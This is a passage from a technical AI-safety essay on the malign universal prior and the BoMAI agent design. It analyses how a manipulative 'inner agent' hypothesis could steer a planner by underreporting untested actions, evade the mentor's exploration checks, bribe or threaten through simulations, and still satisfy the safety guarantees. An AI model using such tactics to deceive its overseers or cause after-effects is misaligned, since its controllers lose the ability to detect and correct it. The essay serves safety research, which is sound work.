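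Christiano and Cohen disagree about how long that definition is. Part of what makes a data stream important is that somebody is using the universal prior to predict it, so the program would need to describe the prior in its own language. Christiano expects this to take far more bits than describing a simple universe where life evolves and the inhabitants can work out what is important by thinking. Cohen considers importance a fairly simple concept, and thinks that describing a universe capable of producing such thinkers has much the same overhead.

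Cohen and Hutter add that if the demon explanation were the simplest, we should believe it about our own lives. Most people don't, which seems like a good reason to reject it if the universal prior starts from the same position as a person does. Wyeth came to doubt that it does.

### Why Wyeth took the argument more seriously

Wyeth had thought that the universal prior was a sound way to reason, so if it gave serious weight to a simulation, that would be a reasonable belief and not an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth changed this view after talking with several researchers. People take it for granted that whatever is predicting the world is also part of it, such as a brain or a machine. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that it is "running on a computer," and it treats data from the inside of a star as no less natural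 than data from a robot's camera.

An honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor connected to a predictor. Wyeth calls the simulators' universe Adversaria. Its inhabitants only want to influence decision makers, so they ignore stars and dust clouds, and a program that simulates them gets most of this information for free. In exchange, the program has to specify Adversaria. Wei Dai had set out the comparison in an earlier exchange with Wyeth, assuming that both universes have the same laws of physics:

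Real planet: laws + starting conditions of our universe + pointer to the planet

Simulated planet: laws + starting conditions of Adversaria + pointer to one simulation

If the two lines are about equally long, each simulation gets about as much weight as the real planet, and Adversaria could run a trillion of them. Under BoMAI's MAP planning, the simulations' weights add up only if a single program covers them all, for example by choosing one at random.

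Wyeth's view changed only partly, because the argument depends on several assumptions about Adversaria. It has to be simple, and it has to evolve intelligent life without having it written in. That life has to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take too many bits. The inhabitants also need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. Wyeth suspects that this desire is a philosophical mistake. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

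In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy argues more broadly that the problem can affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Kosoy's reason is that each hypothesis then needs a rule connecting a world to those observations, and manipulative hypotheses can specify that rule more simply. BoMAI's hypotheses also refer directly to its observations. Kosoy's argument is informal, but if it's right, penalising slow programs won't remove the problem.

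### What each side has to show

Two hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far keep their relative prior weights, as T and M did in the memory example. Leaving out the costs they share, the inner agent's hypothesis leads if

a + tₐ < s + tₛ

Here a is the number of bits needed to specify the agent's universe, signal and motive, and s is the number needed to specify the shortest agent-free method that predicts equally well. The t terms are any penalties for slowness, converted into bits.

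Christiano's side still has to show that this inequality holds for a prior that somebody might use, and Cohen's side still has to find an agent-free method with a small enough s + tₛ. Cohen's itemized guesses favour the agent-free method, but their ranges overlap. The result may also depend on the programming language. Switching languages can change program lengths by more than the gap in dispute, and the inhabitants would concentrate on predictors whose language suits them.

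A difference of a few bits can determine whether an inner agent's hypothesis affects what the outer agent does. If the hypothesis trails its only rival by five bits, it has about 3% of the weight. That is too little to affect a MAP agent's actions, but more than the 2% that worried Cohen in a mixture. If the hypothesis leads by one bit, BoMAI plans with it alone.

BoMAI's reward horizon doesn't appear in the inequality, because a hypothesis's weight depends only on its prior and on how well it predicted the history. Changing the horizon from ten rewards to ten thousand, with the same prior and history, would leave every weight unchanged. The draft's prior did limit computation per episode, but that restricts how much a program can compute, regardless of the goals of any agents inside it. Rewards affect the weights only as numbers to predict, and Christiano's original predictor had no rewards,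 only a camera. The agents inside a hypothesis forecast the rewards without receiving them. They predict well to serve their own goals, and the planner's horizon doesn't make those goals any shorter-term.

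## How could such a hypothesis choose a short-sighted agent's actions?

BoMAI's planner evaluates its options using only the MAP model's predictions. It has no separate knowledge of boilers, so it can't check whether a predicted score is plausible. An inner agent that controls the predictions can therefore make the planner choose an action by giving that action the highest predicted score.

To get BoMAI to take a particular action, the inner agent has to give that action the highest predicted score. It can overstate that action's score or understate the scores of the alternatives. Suppose BoMAI has three possible answers to the woman with the boiler. The mentor would give answer A. Answer B would please her most. Answer C is code for her to type into the boiler's controller. She would like it fairly well, but once she is home, the code would start something that the inner agent wants.

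| Answer | True average score | Promising too much for C | Reporting too little for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Bleed the radiators" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: "Replace the valve" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: "Type in this code" | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Planner's choice | B | C | C |

Both lies make the planner choose C, but the evidence can expose only the first. When BoMAI prints C, the woman's scores average 0.7, which contradicts the predicted 0.95. The second lie, a score of 0 for B, is an off-policy prediction. BoMAI doesn't print B, so it gets no score to check that prediction against.

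An honest hypothesis would also have predicted 0.7 for C, so it gains no weight relative to the lying one, however many times BoMAI prints C. The agent misses out on 0.2 of reward in every episode, and nothing in its history shows the loss. The lie could also be smaller than 0.9, since any report for B below 0.7 would have the same effect.

### The dogmatic prior

Underreporting has a precedent in the theory of AIXI, with a proof. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky or hostile choice of programming language can make AIXI follow almost any policy whatever. They start with an ordinary universal mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and pick a computable policy π. Then they define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever.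 The new prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. (The weights in this kind of prior may add up to less than 1.) While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so ν's share of the weight stays permanently at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01.

Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, ν contributes nothing and ξ contributes at most its 1% share, so the predicted value is below 0.01. If it follows π, both predict whatever π normally earns. AIXI therefore sticks to π unless it already expects π to earn less than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this prior *dogmatic* because the fear of "going to hell" makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

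A MAP planner would do no better with this prior. Over time the true environment could hold nearly all the weight within ξ, but ξ has only 1% of the total. The punishing environment would remain the most probable, so the agent would plan with it alone.

A short horizon doesn't prevent the prior from determining an agent's actions. Leike and Hutter also consider an AIXI with a finite lifetime, which ignores everything after step m. They show that for any policy, computable or not, some universal prior makes it the only optimal policy for all m steps. For finite lifetimes only, they also prove that some universal prior gives every policy the same expected reward. Each program in the underlying language begins with m extra bits, which flip some of the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all possible strings of these bits, the agent's choices don't affect its expected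 reward, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call that language unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps.

These theorems don't show that a reasonable prior would behave this way. Leike and Hutter gave the punishing environment half the initial weight, and the policy π it enforces serves nobody's goals. Still, a hypothesis that threatens punishment can keep its weight forever if the agent always obeys. An inner agent could use the same threat to enforce its own plan instead of π.

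The usual remedy is to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts on it for a while. With the weights above, about one draw in a hundred would pick something other than the punishing environment. If the agent then deviated from π and received an ordinary reward, ν would lose all its weight, because it assigns that outcome probability zero.

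### Getting past the mentor

BoMAI explores by calling in its mentor, and this does make some lies expensive. If a hypothesis reported 0 for everything except C, the first episode in which the mentor chose A would contradict it. In the discussion of Cohen's 2019 draft, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a hypothesis that avoids this problem. In its simplest form it follows three rules:

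- If the mentor might take the proposed action, it reports the true reply and score.
- If the proposed action is the one the inner agent wants, it also reports the truth.
- For any other action, it reports an empty reply and a score of 0.

Shah's version was slightly more general. The hypothesis could assign any scores to the remaining actions, as long as the action with the highest assigned score actually earned that score. Shah concluded that such a hypothesis could make BoMAI take any action at least as good as the mentor's best one.

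The last column of the first table follows these rules. The hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 for A because the mentor might choose it, 0.7 for C because the inner agent wants it, and 0 for B because neither applies. The planner chooses C if it runs the episode, and the mentor chooses A if the mentor runs it. In both cases the reward matches the prediction, and the prediction for B is never tested.

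The hypothesis can't make accurate predictions about an action when the mentor chooses it and false ones when the planner does, because nothing in its input, the history and the proposed actions, shows who is choosing. It always has to predict the result of A accurately, even when a false prediction to the planner would help. It also has to predict what the mentor might do. If the mentor unexpectedly chooses B, the woman's score of 0.9 will show that the prediction for B was false.

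Once BoMAI is confident that the mentor never chooses B, a disagreement about B between the hypothesis and an honest rival adds nothing to the chance of exploring, even if each has half the weight and they contradict each other completely about B. That chance depends on expected information gain, which counts only what BoMAI would learn from an episode that the mentor runs, and BoMAI expects such an episode to leave the disagreement unchanged.

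A real episode has several turns, and BoMAI's planner chooses a policy for all of them. There are an enormous number of alternative policies, but the inner agent doesn't need to consider them one by one. After any message that the mentor wouldn't send and that isn't part of the inner agent's plan, the inner agent can predict empty replies and zero reward for the rest of the episode. BoMAI receives exactly that when the operator opens the door early, as she sometimes does, so the false prediction is equivalent to predicting that she would leave.

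Shah also suspected that such a hypothesis could save computation, since it wouldn't have to work out the true score of every answer it rejects. Cohen replied that the draft's prior counted only the computation for actions the agent takes. That seems to remove the saving, but the hypothesis could still misrepresent B.

### Why BoMAI still does as well as its mentor

Shah's hypothesis is compatible with BoMAI's performance guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues state like this:

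lim inf (as i → ∞) [ V(BoMAI, i) − V(mentor, i) ] ≥ 0, with probability 1

V is the true expected reward for episode i, given everything that happened before it. The limit inferior allows for occasional lapses, but for any margin, however small, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

In the example BoMAI earns 0.7 and the mentor would earn 0.6, so the manipulated agent meets the guarantee comfortably. Each step of the proof also goes through:

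true score of C = predicted score of C = 0.7

predicted score of C ≥ predicted score of A, because the planner chose C

predicted score of A = true score of A = 0.6

The first and last lines are the two prediction theorems, and the middle line is the planning rule. B doesn't appear in the argument, so the inner agent can make B's predicted score arbitrarily wrong.

The guarantee limits what the inner agent can get. If C earned only 0.5, the hypothesis would have to overpredict C's score or underpredict A's. BoMAI's own episodes would test the first error, and the mentor's episodes would test the second for as long as they continued. A better mentor also leaves the inner agent fewer options. If the mentor reliably earned 0.85, C would no longer be good enough.

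However, people would build BoMAI hoping it would far outperform its mentor. Cohen and colleagues speculate that its performance would be vastly superhuman, because it would learn everything that can be learned from its observations. Even with a mentor who wasn't especially good at studying cancer, it could propose groundbreaking cancer research. The inner agent can use any answer that scores between the mentor's level and the best possible score, and this range is wider the more BoMAI could in principle improve on its mentor.

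The range would probably often contain something useful to an inner agent. The operator scores what she reads in the room, and a long message can satisfy her in many ways. A research proposal could be much better than anything the mentor would write, fully deserve its score, and still include one step that the inner agent had chosen for another reason. The performance guarantee sets a minimum on reward but doesn't limit after-effects, so it wouldn't rule out such a proposal.

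### The planner's horizon and the inner agent's

In the example, the planner compares 0.6, 0 and 0.7, which refer only to the current episode. It never wants the after-effect. If the code in answer C did nothing when she typed it in, but the three reports stayed the same, the planner would still choose C.

The inner agent cares about what happens after the episode. It has a goal for next week or next century, works out which answer would serve that goal, and then assigns scores that make this answer look best for the next ten minutes. The planner's horizon affects only the period the scores must cover. The inner agent could pursue the same goal by ranking answers by one reward in a single-exchange episode, or policies by the sum of a thousand rewards in a thousand-exchange episode.

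If the predictions were honest, a planner indifferent to after-effects would choose a dangerous answer only by accident. Here, the inner agent has chosen the predictions to bring about the after-effects it prefers.

A short horizon makes the inner agent's job easier in one respect. Suppose C's code would eventually destroy the room, after which there would be no more episodes. A planner that added up the rewards of ten episodes would compare 0.7 for C with 6 for repeating A ten times. It would choose A if both reports were truthful, so the inner agent would have to lie about one of them to get C chosen. BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, so it compares 0.7 with 0.6 and chooses C without any lie. This is only a weak argument for a long horizon, because a long-horizon agent has its own reasons to seek power and would discover a lie about C's long-run effects only after the damage.

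Manipulation also differs from giving the planner a bad incentive, as the memory-tampering model does. Under that model, the planner itself searches for ways to get the stored score changed, and would use outside power to do it. Under Shah's hypothesis, the inner agent does the searching, and the planner gains nothing from outside power. If a fourth answer, D, would bring about the same after-effect more reliably but the hypothesis gave it a score of 0.69, BoMAI would reject it.

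Shah drew this distinction to explain why the draft's arguments didn't seem to address the construction. Those arguments concerned world-models that give BoMAI bad incentives, whereas Shah was imagining a world-model with malicious goals of its own. Cohen thought the draft's assumptions would still exclude the harmful versions. Someone who checked only the planner's objective would find nothing wrong, because it is the same objective that an unmanipulated BoMAI has.

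### Can a simulator bribe a myopic agent?

An inner agent might also make promises that come true in its own world. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an article on the wiki Arbital, describes how this could give distant minds influence over an AI on Earth. Christiano had already raised the problem, and Rolf Nelson had earlier proposed a narrower version.

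Suppose a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, runs a million simulations of our AI. The copies receive the same inputs as the original, so our AI can't tell whether it is one of them. If it considers itself equally likely to be any of the million and one, it will conclude that it is almost certainly in a simulation. The most probable explanation of its inputs is then a simulation that the superintelligence controls.

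Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with AIs whose goals refer to the causes of their inputs. For example, an AI built to do what its programmers mean might model the people whose keystrokes it receives and try to satisfy them. If it comes to believe that a superintelligence is producing those keystrokes, the superintelligence can influence what the AI thinks it should do. The superintelligence doesn't have to send anything to Earth, because the harm comes from the AI's own model of it.

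The plan makes sense only if our AI predicts that the superintelligence would run the simulations, and the superintelligence treats its decision as linked to that prediction. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning *logical decision theory*. The superintelligence could gain control over everything that our AI might go on to control, and running the simulations would take comparatively little computing. It would prefer not to run any, as long as our AI still expected them.

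BoMAI doesn't quite fit the description. Its objective refers to reward, regardless of who types it in. But whoever runs a simulated copy of BoMAI also controls the copy's reward, so they can reward the copy for giving the answer they want.

Whether this works depends on how much weight the agent gives to being in a simulation. Suppose an agent that plans on a mixture gives this possibility a share p of its weight and otherwise predicts the true scores. The simulators want C, and its main rival is B. They have several ways to influence the comparison:

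| What happens to the simulated copies | Predicted score of C | Predicted score of B | The agent chooses C if |
|---|---|---|---|
| They get 1 for C | 0.7 + 0.3p | 0.9 | p is above 67% |
| They get 0 for B | 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.9p | p is above 22% |
| They get 1 for C and 0 for B | 0.7 + 0.3p | 0.9 − 0.9p | p is above 17% |
| They get a large reward for C after the episode | 0.7 | 0.9 | never |

A bribe can work on a myopic agent as long as the reward arrives before the episode ends. The simulators decide when to give the reward, and they have no particular reason to wait. They can immediately reward copies of the agent for an action that benefits the simulators a thousand years later.

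The threat in the second row needs much less weight than the bribe in the first, partly because of the numbers in the example. C already earns 0.7, so the simulators can add at most 0.3 to it, but they can take 0.9 away from B. These thresholds don't apply to a MAP agent like BoMAI, which plans as though p were 100% if the simulation hypothesis ranks first and as though p were zero otherwise.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which is about AIs that pursue reward and similar measures of success, discusses two related possibilities as speculative. In the first, an AI with a longer horizon might help future AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards. A myopic AI would ignore a reward that came so late. The second, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, involves a myopic AI that believes it is in a simulation.

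The real BoMAI would find out that the bribe was false when it printed C expecting a score of 1 and the woman typed something like 0.7. The simulated copies would receive the promised reward but the original would not, so the simulation hypothesis would lose weight. The threat about B would remain untested, as in Shah's construction. An inner agent that hopes to influence more than a few episodes would therefore do better to rely on threats.

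Commenters on Arbital disagreed about how serious the problem is. One hoped that an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation would conclude that it wasn't. The commenter thought an AI that was still 99.999% convinced after tens of thousands of such errors would have failed at learning. The commenter added that even a few errors could be dangerous, because they could happen in every prediction system at once and continue until a person stepped in.

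Someone asked in a reply whether the belief is an error. Simulating an early AI takes little compute, so the superintelligence might really run the million copies. Almost every AI that believed it was in a simulation would then be right, and a method that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help. This seems correct for the AI's belief before the reward arrives. An original that receives 0.7 after printing C has evidence that no copy rewarded by the superintelligence has, but this evidence arrives too late to change what it printed.

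Yudkowsky's article warns against designs in which the AI's beliefs about its environment could lead to catastrophe without any check from an input that people set directly. BoMAI's reward is such an input, since the woman types it herself and no distant superintelligence can change it. But the planner acts on a prediction of the reward before she enters her score, so the score can correct the next episode's plan but not the current one.

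None of this requires BoMAI to reason in an unusual way, but researchers have also worried about myopic agents that do. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One gives it a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The other gives it a reward of -1 but gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. A myopic agent should press the first, but it might press the second if it suspects that its past self is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Rubi and Johannes, in *underspecification of oracle ai*, argue more generally that an agent can lose the benefits of myopia if it treats its choice as evidence about what its past and future copies do. It might accept a worse result now because doing so is evidence that the copies will help it in return.

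Cohen described BoMAI as a causal decision theorist, meaning it considers only what its actions cause. That should protect it from bargains between episodes, but it doesn't protect it from the simulators' bribe, because the simulation hypothesis predicts the reward as an ordinary consequence of printing C.

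## How many false predictions can the hypothesis afford?

An inner agent that only underreports the alternatives can keep its influence indefinitely. One that makes false promises loses weight each time a promise fails, and Bayes' rule determines how much. When a manipulative hypothesis and an honest one give different probabilities to something BoMAI then observes, the ratio of their weights changes by the ratio of those probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

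new lead = old lead − log₂ [ P(outcome | honest) / P(outcome | manipulative) ]

The lead is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the manipulative hypothesis's weight to the honest one's. A lead of 20 bits means the manipulative hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the honest one.

Suppose the manipulative hypothesis starts with that lead, and the honest hypothesis is the true one. The inner agent wants BoMAI to print the code for the boiler, so it promises a score of 1. The woman types 0.7. The true model had given that score a probability of 0.9, and the manipulative one had given it 0.001. The ratio is 900, so the false promise costs about 9.8 bits. If the inner agent does the same thing in every episode, this is what happens:

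| Episode | Lead at the start (bits) | Hypothesis that BoMAI plans with | Lead at the end (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | Manipulative | 10.2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | Manipulative | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Manipulative | −9.4 |
| 4 | −9.4 | Honest | |

The inner agent steers three episodes. Its hypothesis begins the third with a lead of only 0.4 bits, but a MAP agent follows the leading hypothesis regardless of the size of the lead, so the inner agent has as much control in episode 3 as in episode 1.

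Smaller exaggerations last much longer. Suppose the woman only ever types 0 or 1, and that the valve answer really earns a 1 with probability 0.9 and the code with probability 0.7. The inner agent only has to put the code's chance slightly above the valve's, say at 0.91. Each time the code succeeds, the manipulative hypothesis gains 0.38 bits, because it gave success a higher probability than the true model did, and each time the code fails, it loses 1.74 bits. The average loss is about 0.26 bits per episode, so a lead of 20 bits lasts for roughly 78 episodes.

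Falsely predicting a score of 0 for the valve answer still carries no penalty, so an inner agent would need to overstate scores only for actions that really score worse than the mentor's.

### Where the lead comes from

On average, no hypothesis gains weight relative to the true one. A hypothesis can gain weight for a while through lucky predictions, but if it has much more weight than the true one, most of that difference has to come from the prior.

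A capable inner agent could build up a lead over honest approximations of the true world-model by predicting better than they do. Cohen accepted in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that, on a human timescale, BoMAI might basically never use a world-model that matches the true probabilities. It would instead use the best approximation it had found so far that needed less computation. If the inner agent gives the observed replies a probability of 0.9 where its best honest rival gives 0.8, it gains 0.17 bits per reply. After 58 such replies, it has gained enough to offset one more 9.8-bit lie.

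### The bound on total error

A Bayesian predictor that gives the true hypothesis prior weight w assigns any history at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. The predictor's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the history gets.

Solomonoff used this in 1978 to bound the prediction errors themselves. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, state the result like this:

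Σₜ E Σₐ [ μ(a) − ξ(a) ]² ≤ ln(1/w)

Here μ(a) is the true probability that the next observation is a, and ξ(a) is the mixture's probability for it. The sums run over every possible observation and infinitely many time steps. If the world is deterministic, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a simpler version, in which the probabilities that the predictor assigns to things that don't happen add up to at most ln(1/w) over all time.

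This guarantee holds for any computable world, and it keeps the total squared error finite. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to specify, the total is at most about 693. A prediction that gives probability 1 to something that doesn't happen adds 2, the most any prediction can add, so the bound allows more than 300 of them.

The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Poland and Hutter point out that it gives no rate of convergence, since the errors don't have to shrink steadily. A predictor could be nearly perfect for a million episodes and then be completely wrong once. The sum also doesn't weight errors by their consequences. A wrong forecast adds at most 2 whether it leads to a cold house or to a catastrophe. An inner agent that lies only in the most important episode therefore stays well within the bound.

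Leike and Hutter also point out that when the true program is longer than the number of predictions an agent will ever make, the bound doesn't guarantee that any of those predictions will be right.

Real systems only approximate a Bayesian mixture, and this can make the worst case much worse. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose overall loss is slightly above the ideal. Li and Teng take a history that is very unlikely under the mixture but certain to occur in one particular world, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. Because the history is so unlikely, the extra error stays small when averaged over worlds according to the prior. If the history has a probability of about one in a million, an excess loss of a thousandth of a bit allows roughly 1,000 useless predictions in a row. The result shows that a predictor can have an excellent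 average score and still fail badly in one rare situation, though the paper isn't about inner agents.

### When does the trouble stop?

Wei Dai and Christiano discussed this limitation in their 2019 exchange about Wei Dai's simulated aliens. Christiano said that the draft's theorem allowed the aliens to cause trouble "any finite number of times". Each time they made the agent do something strange, their model would lose some probability, so after some episode they would stop. He added that this assumed people could run enough episodes without anything bad happening in the meantime.

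Wei Dai asked for a concrete bound on how long that would take, and whether it was exponential or "something more reasonable". Wei Dai also noted that the answer might be only of academic interest if even one bad episode could be disastrous. People needed a guarantee about every episode, or a limit on the total damage.

Cohen had no such bound. The closest discussion was in an appendix to the draft, but Cohen hadn't yet thought it through carefully. Wei Dai also objected to the draft's claim that "everything is conspiring to make the agent benign" for the agent's entire lifetime. Cohen agreed that this would be misleading if aliens could control BoMAI early on, but didn't think they would. The published paper by Cohen and colleagues keeps a similar sentence, and says that they can offer only informal claims about the period before BoMAI is almost definitely unambitious.

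Christiano's reply is right about false promises but not about underreporting, because the hypothesis can make the agent do something strange without making any prediction that BoMAI tests. Christiano acknowledged elsewhere in the same discussion that a bad model can still do harm if it predicts correctly on-policy and assigns lower rewards off-policy. So "finitely often" applies to the false predictions that BoMAI tests, and an inner agent may be able to steer BoMAI forever without making any more of them.

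In a related exchange about memory tampering, Christiano argued that an agent would act on a bad model only finitely often, because the model would lose weight each time its predictions failed. Cohen called this "trial and error, applied to unsafe policies" and wanted a proof of safety that didn't rely on it. That seems the right standard, since an agent that learns not to trust a hypothesis only after the hypothesis has caused a catastrophe isn't much use.

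### Pooling weight and taking turns

In a mixture, several manipulative hypotheses can together change the planner's choice even when each has too little weight to do so alone. Suppose an honest hypothesis has 60% of the weight and four manipulative ones have 10% each. All five correctly predict a score of 0.7 for the code. The honest hypothesis also correctly predicts 0.9 for the valve answer, but the four manipulative ones predict 0. The mixture therefore predicts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for the valve answer, and the planner chooses the code. If only one of the four had predicted 0, the mixture would have predicted 0.81, and the planner would have chosen the valve answer. A MAP agent uses only the most probable hypothesis, which here is the honest one, so the manipulative hypotheses' combined 40% has no effect.

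A MAP predictor, which picks the most probable hypothesis and uses it alone, has a much weaker guarantee than a mixture. Poland and Hutter prove that its total squared error is at most 21/w, where w is the true hypothesis's initial weight. The corresponding bound for a mixture is ln(1/w). If w is about a millionth, the bound is 22 million for the MAP predictor and 14 for the mixture. Poland and Hutter also show that, apart from the constant, the MAP bound can't be improved in general.

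One of their examples shows the difference between a mixture and a MAP predictor. Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal weight, where the true one predicts a 1 at every step forever. Each of the other 999 predicts 1s until it switches permanently to 0s, the first at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. At each of these steps, only one surviving hypothesis makes a false prediction. A mixture gives that hypothesis little weight until close to the end, because many others survive, and the probabilities it gives to false predictions over all 999 steps add up to about 6.5. A MAP predictor has to pick one of the tied hypotheses, and if it always picks the one that is about to switch, it makes 999 mistakes in a row.

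Even without ties, a MAP predictor can make many more errors than a mixture. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, considers deterministic hypotheses in order of complexity. If the true one is number m on the list, a MAP predictor can make up to m − 1 errors, because it may have to try and reject every simpler hypothesis first. A mixture makes about 2 log₂ m errors. If m is one million, that is up to 999,999 errors for MAP and about 40 for the mixture.

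MAP planning therefore stops manipulative hypotheses from combining their weight, but they can still manipulate BoMAI one at a time. Suppose 1,000 of them each lead the honest hypothesis by 5 bits, and each would make a false prediction in a different episode. Whenever the top-ranked one makes its false prediction, it loses 9.8 bits and drops behind the honest hypothesis, and another moves into first place. If each happens to rank first when its episode arrives, BoMAI goes through 1,000 manipulated episodes. If BoMAI planned with a mixture instead, the other 999 would outweigh each false prediction. The manipulative hypotheses could only succeed by making false predictions in the same episode, and then they would all lose weight together.

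This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that the simplest inner agents would choose dates that differ in this way. Still, to tell how many episodes are at risk for a MAP agent, we need to know both how many false predictions one hypothesis can make before the agent rejects it and how many manipulative hypotheses start ahead of the honest one. Since the weights sum to at most 1, fewer than 1/w hypotheses can start with more weight than the honest one, but that could still be an enormous number.

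### What short episodes change

A short episode limits how long a false promise can go untested. Hutter's results on multistep prediction support this. When a predictor forecasts h steps ahead, the error bounds for both MAP and mixtures grow in proportion to h, because a forecast might be wrong only at its last step, and the predictor can repeat the mistake h times before that step is observed. If the forecast covers the whole infinite future, both methods still become accurate eventually, but the number of errors has no explicit bound. For example, a hypothesis might predict 1s forever when the truth changes to 0s at step n, and n can be as large as you like.

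The definitions let us apply this to manipulation, although Hutter doesn't do so. An inner agent could promise an agent that adds up all its future rewards the maximum reward forever, provided it follows instructions for the next 1,000 episodes. During those episodes, the inner agent can predict everything honestly, so the hypothesis loses no weight. With the same 20-bit lead and 9.8 bits lost per broken promise, three such promises could steer the agent for 3,000 episodes. BoMAI counts only the current episode's reward, so a promise can influence it only if the reward is due before the episode ends, and three broken promises could steer it for only three episodes.

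Short episodes also let BoMAI change its MAP model sooner, since it does so only between episodes. If the first reward in an episode contradicts the hypothesis, BoMAI still follows that hypothesis's plan for the other 999 exchanges when the episode has 1,000, but for only nine when it has ten.

The drawback is that harm done after the episode never reduces the episode's score, so the inner agent doesn't even have to lie about it. It can correctly predict that the woman will come back next week and report a flooded kitchen, and the planner will ignore this because it doesn't affect today's rewards. When she does report the flood, the manipulative hypothesis keeps its weight, and may even gain weight relative to honest hypotheses that failed to predict the flood. With a longer horizon, the inner agent would probably have had to lie about the flood, and the false prediction would have reduced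 the hypothesis's weight.

The weight a hypothesis loses also matters only if more episodes follow. If the code destroys the computer or gives somebody else control of it, the 9.8-bit penalty never affects another decision. An inner agent that needs just one episode can therefore use up its entire lead in that episode.

Short episodes therefore help most against an inner agent that needs BoMAI's long-term cooperation and has to make false promises to get it, and least against one that can get what it wants from a single well-chosen message.

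### What the mentor tests

The mentor's visits make it risky for a hypothesis to understate the probability of the mentor's usual answer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI can't hold such a false belief forever. Suppose the MAP model's probability for some sequence of events under the mentor kept differing from the true probability by at least ε. If those events happened, the relative weight of the two hypotheses would change by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). The true hypothesis always keeps some minimum share of the weight, so BoMAI would keep expecting to learn at least some fixed amount by letting the mentor take over. Its probability of exploring would then stay above some positive number. But they have already proved that this probability falls to zero, so the difference can't persist.

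Eliminating the manipulative hypothesis could take a very long time, because BoMAI uses its own weights on the hypotheses to calculate how much it expects to learn. Suppose there are only two hypotheses and the manipulative one leads by 20 bits. Each predicts with certainty what will happen when the mentor gives answer A, and the two predictions contradict each other. BoMAI is almost sure that the manipulative hypothesis is right, so it expects to learn only about 0.00002 bits from the mentor. With the exploration constant η set to 1, the mentor takes over about once in 49,000 episodes. One such episode would eliminate the manipulative hypothesis, but the hypothesis's large lead makes that episode unlikely. Setting η to 1,000 would bring the mentor in about once every 49 episodes, but the mentor would have much more work to do whenever BoMAI is uncertain.

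Cohen and colleagues also note that the expected information gain limits BoMAI's prediction error, but BoMAI can't calculate by how much. A low probability of exploring may mean that its predictions are good, or that it gives too little weight to the hypothesis that would correct them.

Answers the mentor rarely gives are even harder to test. If the mentor would give the valve answer in one visit out of a thousand, a disagreement about that answer gives BoMAI a thousandth of the reason to explore. With the same two hypotheses, the mentor would visit once in 49 million episodes, and only one visit in a thousand would include the valve answer. Other uncertainties might lead BoMAI to call the mentor sooner, but visits can't test an answer the mentor would never give.

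Cohen suggested letting the mentor run all of the first E episodes, so that BoMAI would have plenty of experience before it took control. This would catch hypotheses that predict the mentor's results badly, but it wouldn't help much against an inner agent that predicts honestly until the planner takes over. Cohen acknowledged that even with a large E, BoMAI might not be benign for a period afterward, while it was still learning the effects of its own choices. Cohen couldn't think of a world-model that would plausibly be both dangerous and ranked first during that period, but didn't treat this as strong evidence, having taken months to notice the problem of memory tampering.

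## Does BoMAI's safety theorem exclude such a hypothesis?

Shah's hypothesis makes false predictions only about answers that neither the planner nor the mentor ever gives, so no evidence will count against it. Within BoMAI's design, only the prior could exclude it. Cohen and colleagues designed the prior with a safety theorem in mind. They prove that, given one assumption and a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it plans only with "benign" world-models. However, a world-model can seemingly be benign in their sense and still contain an inner agent that picks BoMAI's answers for their after-effects.

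### What "benign" means

Roughly, a world-model is benign if it doesn't treat an episode's rewards as depending on outside events that the episode's actions cause. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can't be the actual definition. A world-model outputs numbers, and a flood in a real kitchen can't cause a number inside a simulation. They therefore define the term through the real quantities that the numbers match:

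- A *real-world feature* F assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world, though it may have no value in some of them. "The score the operator has just typed" is an example.
- F is *properly timed* if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions. F(i, j) is its first value after action j of episode i.
- A world-model ν *models* F if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every step, the reward that ν predicts has the same probability distribution as F(i, j) would have in the real world.
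- A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature F such that F(i, j) does not causally descend from any outside-world feature that causally descends from the actions of episode i.

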